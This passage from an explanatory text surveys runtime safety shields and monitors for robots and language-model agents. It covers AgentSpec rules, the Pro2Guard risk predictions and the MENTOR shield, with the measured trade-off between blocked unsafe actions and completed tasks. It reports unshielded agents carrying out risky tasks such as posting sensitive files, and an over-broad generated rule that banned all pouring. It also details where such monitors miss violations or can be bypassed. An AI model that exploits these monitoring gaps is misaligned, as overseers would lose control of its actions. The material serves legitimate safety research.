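All three methods with a critic used the same recovery policy. SEVI without the uncertainty estimate did about as well as the SQRL-style critic, so most of the improvement came from switching to the recovery policy when the critic was unsure. The benefit was smaller in a simulated task where the robot carried a nut to a peg, with unsafe events falling from 358 to 310. Preparation for the USB task included 200 recovery demonstrations by a person operating the arm, and 50 successful and 50 failed runs to set the thresholds.

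Shithil and Liu also measured how well the critics distinguished safe runs from unsafe ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. When they added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, the SQRL-style critic's accuracy on the USB task fell from 70% to 58%, and SEVI's fell from 84% to 74%. SEVI missed 43% of the unsafe runs in these conditions. It also offers no formal guarantee.

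## Runtime enforcement for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing tool calls, which are text commands that another program carries out, for example to send an email, delete a file or transfer money. The result comes back as text for the agent's next step. A robot arm has a fixed set of joints and sensors, so its designers know in advance what a shield will have to measure. A language-model agent's state, by contrast, includes the whole conversation and every file and account within its reach, and its action can be almost any text. Nobody can list every possible state and action, so a shield first has to reduce them to a few facts that a program can check.

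### Trigger, condition and response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for writing such checks as rules. Suppose a user tells an agent with access to a bank account to send $100 to Bob. The user's son is called Bob, but so is a new colleague. One rule covers this case:

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent is about to make a transfer |
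| Condition | The recipient is not a family member |
| Response | Ask the user to confirm |

AgentSpec pauses the agent after it writes the tool call and before the call runs. The condition is a short function in ordinary code that reads the user's request and the record of the run so far, then returns true or false. This function turns text into a state by reducing everything about Bob to whether he is family. If it only compared first names, the colleague would get the money without the user being asked. Instead of asking the user, AgentSpec can also stop the run, have the language model reconsider, or carry out a fixed action such as slowing a car down.

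A rule can also depend on earlier steps. When a household robot is told to fill a mug and pour the water onto a laptop, every step before the last is harmless. Pouring triggers the rule, and its condition checks the target against a list of things that may get wet. This rule covered 96 of the 250 risky household tasks in the tests.

### What the rules caught

Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The reported success rate of over 90% fits these numbers only if we exclude the 58 programs in two categories where the agent's code did not contain the risk. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, let a different 58 through as harmless, and stopped the remaining 275.

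In the household tests, the unprotected agent carried out up to 79% of the unsafe tasks, depending on the hazard. With the rules it carried out none, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating the conditions took one to three milliseconds, while an average run lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

However, the researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. In a harder test, OpenAI's model o1 wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the cases. Its rules flagged 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases. For the household robot, Wang and colleagues report 96% precision and 71% recall, so nearly all the flagged actions were unsafe, but the rules missed 29% of the unsafe ones. One of o1's rules protected only the files mentioned in its examples. Another banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

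### Predicting from recorded runs

A rule like the one about pouring responds only at the last moment. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Pro2Guard*, tried to intervene earlier by estimating where a run is heading. (A later version calls the system ProbGuard.)

Suppose the unsafe state is a fork inside a microwave that is switched on. There are four possible states, depending on whether the fork is inside and whether the microwave is on. The program assigns each moment of the recorded runs to one of these states and counts how often one state follows another. In this example, 31 of the 184 recorded steps from the starting state led to one particular other state, so the estimated probability of that transition is about 17%. The program also adds a small constant to the count of every transition that makes sense, so that it doesn't treat those missing from the recordings as impossible.

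The result is a Markov chain, which is an MDP without separate actions, because the probabilities already include the agent's choices. Model checking then gives the chance of eventually reaching the unsafe state, which is 4% from the start and 34% once the fork is in the microwave. With a risk limit of 5%, the monitor does nothing at the start and intervenes as soon as the agent puts the fork inside, two steps before the unsafe state.

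These percentages, including the 34%, are the risk if the agent keeps behaving as it did in the recordings, so a developer who replaces the language model needs new recordings. The percentages in the PAC-MAN shield instead assumed the safest possible play from then on.

The two facts also leave out what the user asked for. Suppose a third of the recorded runs with a fork in the microwave came from requests to heat the fork, and all of these ended with the microwave on, while the rest came from requests to tidy up, and none of them did. The model would predict a risk of about 33% for both requests, although the true risk is 100% for the first and zero for the second. Wang and Sun acknowledge that a coarse set of facts can hide such dependence on history, and that their statistical guarantee doesn't cover it. *SafetyDrift* (2026), which uses a similar model, found that the point of no return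 depends on the type of task.

### Fewer accidents, fewer finished tasks

Wang and Sun tested the monitor on simulated household tasks. They built the model from 30 recorded runs per task and tested each setting with five runs. A run could count as completed even if it passed through an unsafe state.

| Enforcement | Unsafe runs | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| AgentSpec | 19.8% | 59.4% |
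| Stop at a 10% risk limit | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop at a 30% risk limit | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop at a 50% risk limit | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop at a 70% risk limit | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Reconsider at a 10% risk limit | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented 94% of the unsafe outcomes, but the agent finished only one task in ten. At a 50% limit, stopping the agent was worse than AgentSpec on both safety and task completion. The best compromise was to explain the predicted risk to the language model and have it reconsider. The monitor added 5 to 28 milliseconds per decision for models with up to 16 states, but each additional fact can double the number of states, as each dot did in PAC-MAN.

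In seven driving scenarios, the monitor with a 30% limit warned of every violation 0.8 to 39 seconds ahead. The later version of the work also tested safe drives, and at the same limit the monitor raised a false alarm on every one. A 70% limit eliminated the false alarms, but in the earlier tests it had missed the violations in six of the seven scenarios. The monitor changed somewhat between versions, so the results may not be exactly comparable. One likely reason for the false alarms is that the recordings came from dangerous situations. In a left-turn stress test, the model's estimated collision risk was at least 42% even with nobody ahead, so any lower limit would trigger an alarm on every drive.

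Thirty recordings are also too few for the guarantee. Wang and Sun calculate that the household models need between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs to keep the error within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. For a simple frequency estimated from 30 runs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 25 points on either side, which is large for a monitor with a 10% limit.

A language model can also make the predictions, without any counting. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with four recent models in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. When a predicted violation blocked the action, safety scores on digital workflows rose by 3 to 10 points, while task completion fell by up to 8 points and the agents used 6.3 times as much text. On household tasks, the share of confirmed safe successes rose for one model and fell for the other three. Some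 of the safety gains persisted when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent think again. The same could be true of the reconsideration setting in the table above.

### Telling the agent what it may do next

An agent that learns only that its action was blocked may try it again. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that a task ends safely, and that AgentSpec and ProbGuard offer guarantees for only one step or a short horizon.

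*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this with rules about the order of tool calls, such as requiring a customer-service agent to identify a customer before opening an order. A solver checks whether the proposed call would break a rule given everything that has happened so far. If it would, the language model has to write a different call. Compliance rose from 77% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 84% to 100% for GPT-5, and both models completed slightly more tasks. With open models, average compliance was 38% without protection, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with the solver. The 100% follows from the design, since no call that breaks a formal rule can run, and it doesn't show that the formal rules match what the company intended.

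*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), whose name is unrelated to the pessimistic agent's mentor, reports the strongest comparable result of that year. A language model translates a company's manual into formal rules once. A program then treats these rules as a game between the agent and its environment, as in the water-tank shield, and computes which calls would make a violation unavoidable and which would advance the task.

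Suppose the manual requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 kilometres, and allows business class only for urgent trips when economy is full. The user asks for a business-class flight from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. If the agent tries to book at once, the shield blocks the call and suggests checking the distance. The distance is 700 kilometres, so a flight is allowed. If the agent then tries to book business class, the shield blocks that too and suggests the same flight in economy. In a similar task, AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but in five of them the agent never booked anything.

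Anand and colleagues tested the shield on 191 office, game, retail and airline tasks, running each one five times. The table shows the average share of successful runs, calculated from each task group's results.

| Agent | No shield | AgentSpec | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 26% | 32% | 54% |
| Gemma 4 | 46% | 48% | 65% |
| Qwen3 | 46% | 55% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6 | 61% | 65% | 67% |

Anand and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules with their own translation method, but AgentSpec's rule generator gave comparable results. The shielded Qwen3, a small open model, did better than an unshielded GPT-5.4 mini, which succeeded in 56% of runs. The most capable agent in the table gained the least, so the results don't show how much the shield would help the best current models. For the two fastest agents, the shield added at most 0.3 seconds per call.

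### Which guarantees remain

Runtime enforcement fully keeps one part of a shield's guarantee, because an ordinary program checks every tool call before it runs, whatever the language model writes. But its rules cover only the actions and facts they name, whereas the water-tank shield covered every state the tank could be in. An agent that can run code can cause an effect in more ways than the rule writers can foresee.

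Ray describes more exactly what such a check can enforce. A program can enforce a limit on daily transfers without error by adding up the amounts, but a ban on emailing personal information needs a judge to decide what counts as personal, and the judge can make mistakes. With the same information, a judge that misses fewer violations will generally block more harmless emails.

MENTOR also depends on such a judge, because a second language model, the labeller, converts the task and some tool results into the labels that the rules use. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, the shielded Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 80% of the game tasks. With the same formal rules but five open models that had no special training for labelling, it did so on between 2% and 7% of tasks. With a small open model trained on GPT-4.1's labels, it did so on 68%.

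Ray also proves that no check of this kind can enforce a rule such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The check can't reverse a payment that has gone through, and blocking the payment would also stop an agent that was going to confirm it. MENTOR can block an agent from finishing while such a duty is unmet, but it can't make the agent fulfil it. In the tests, it stopped blocking after 25 tool calls.
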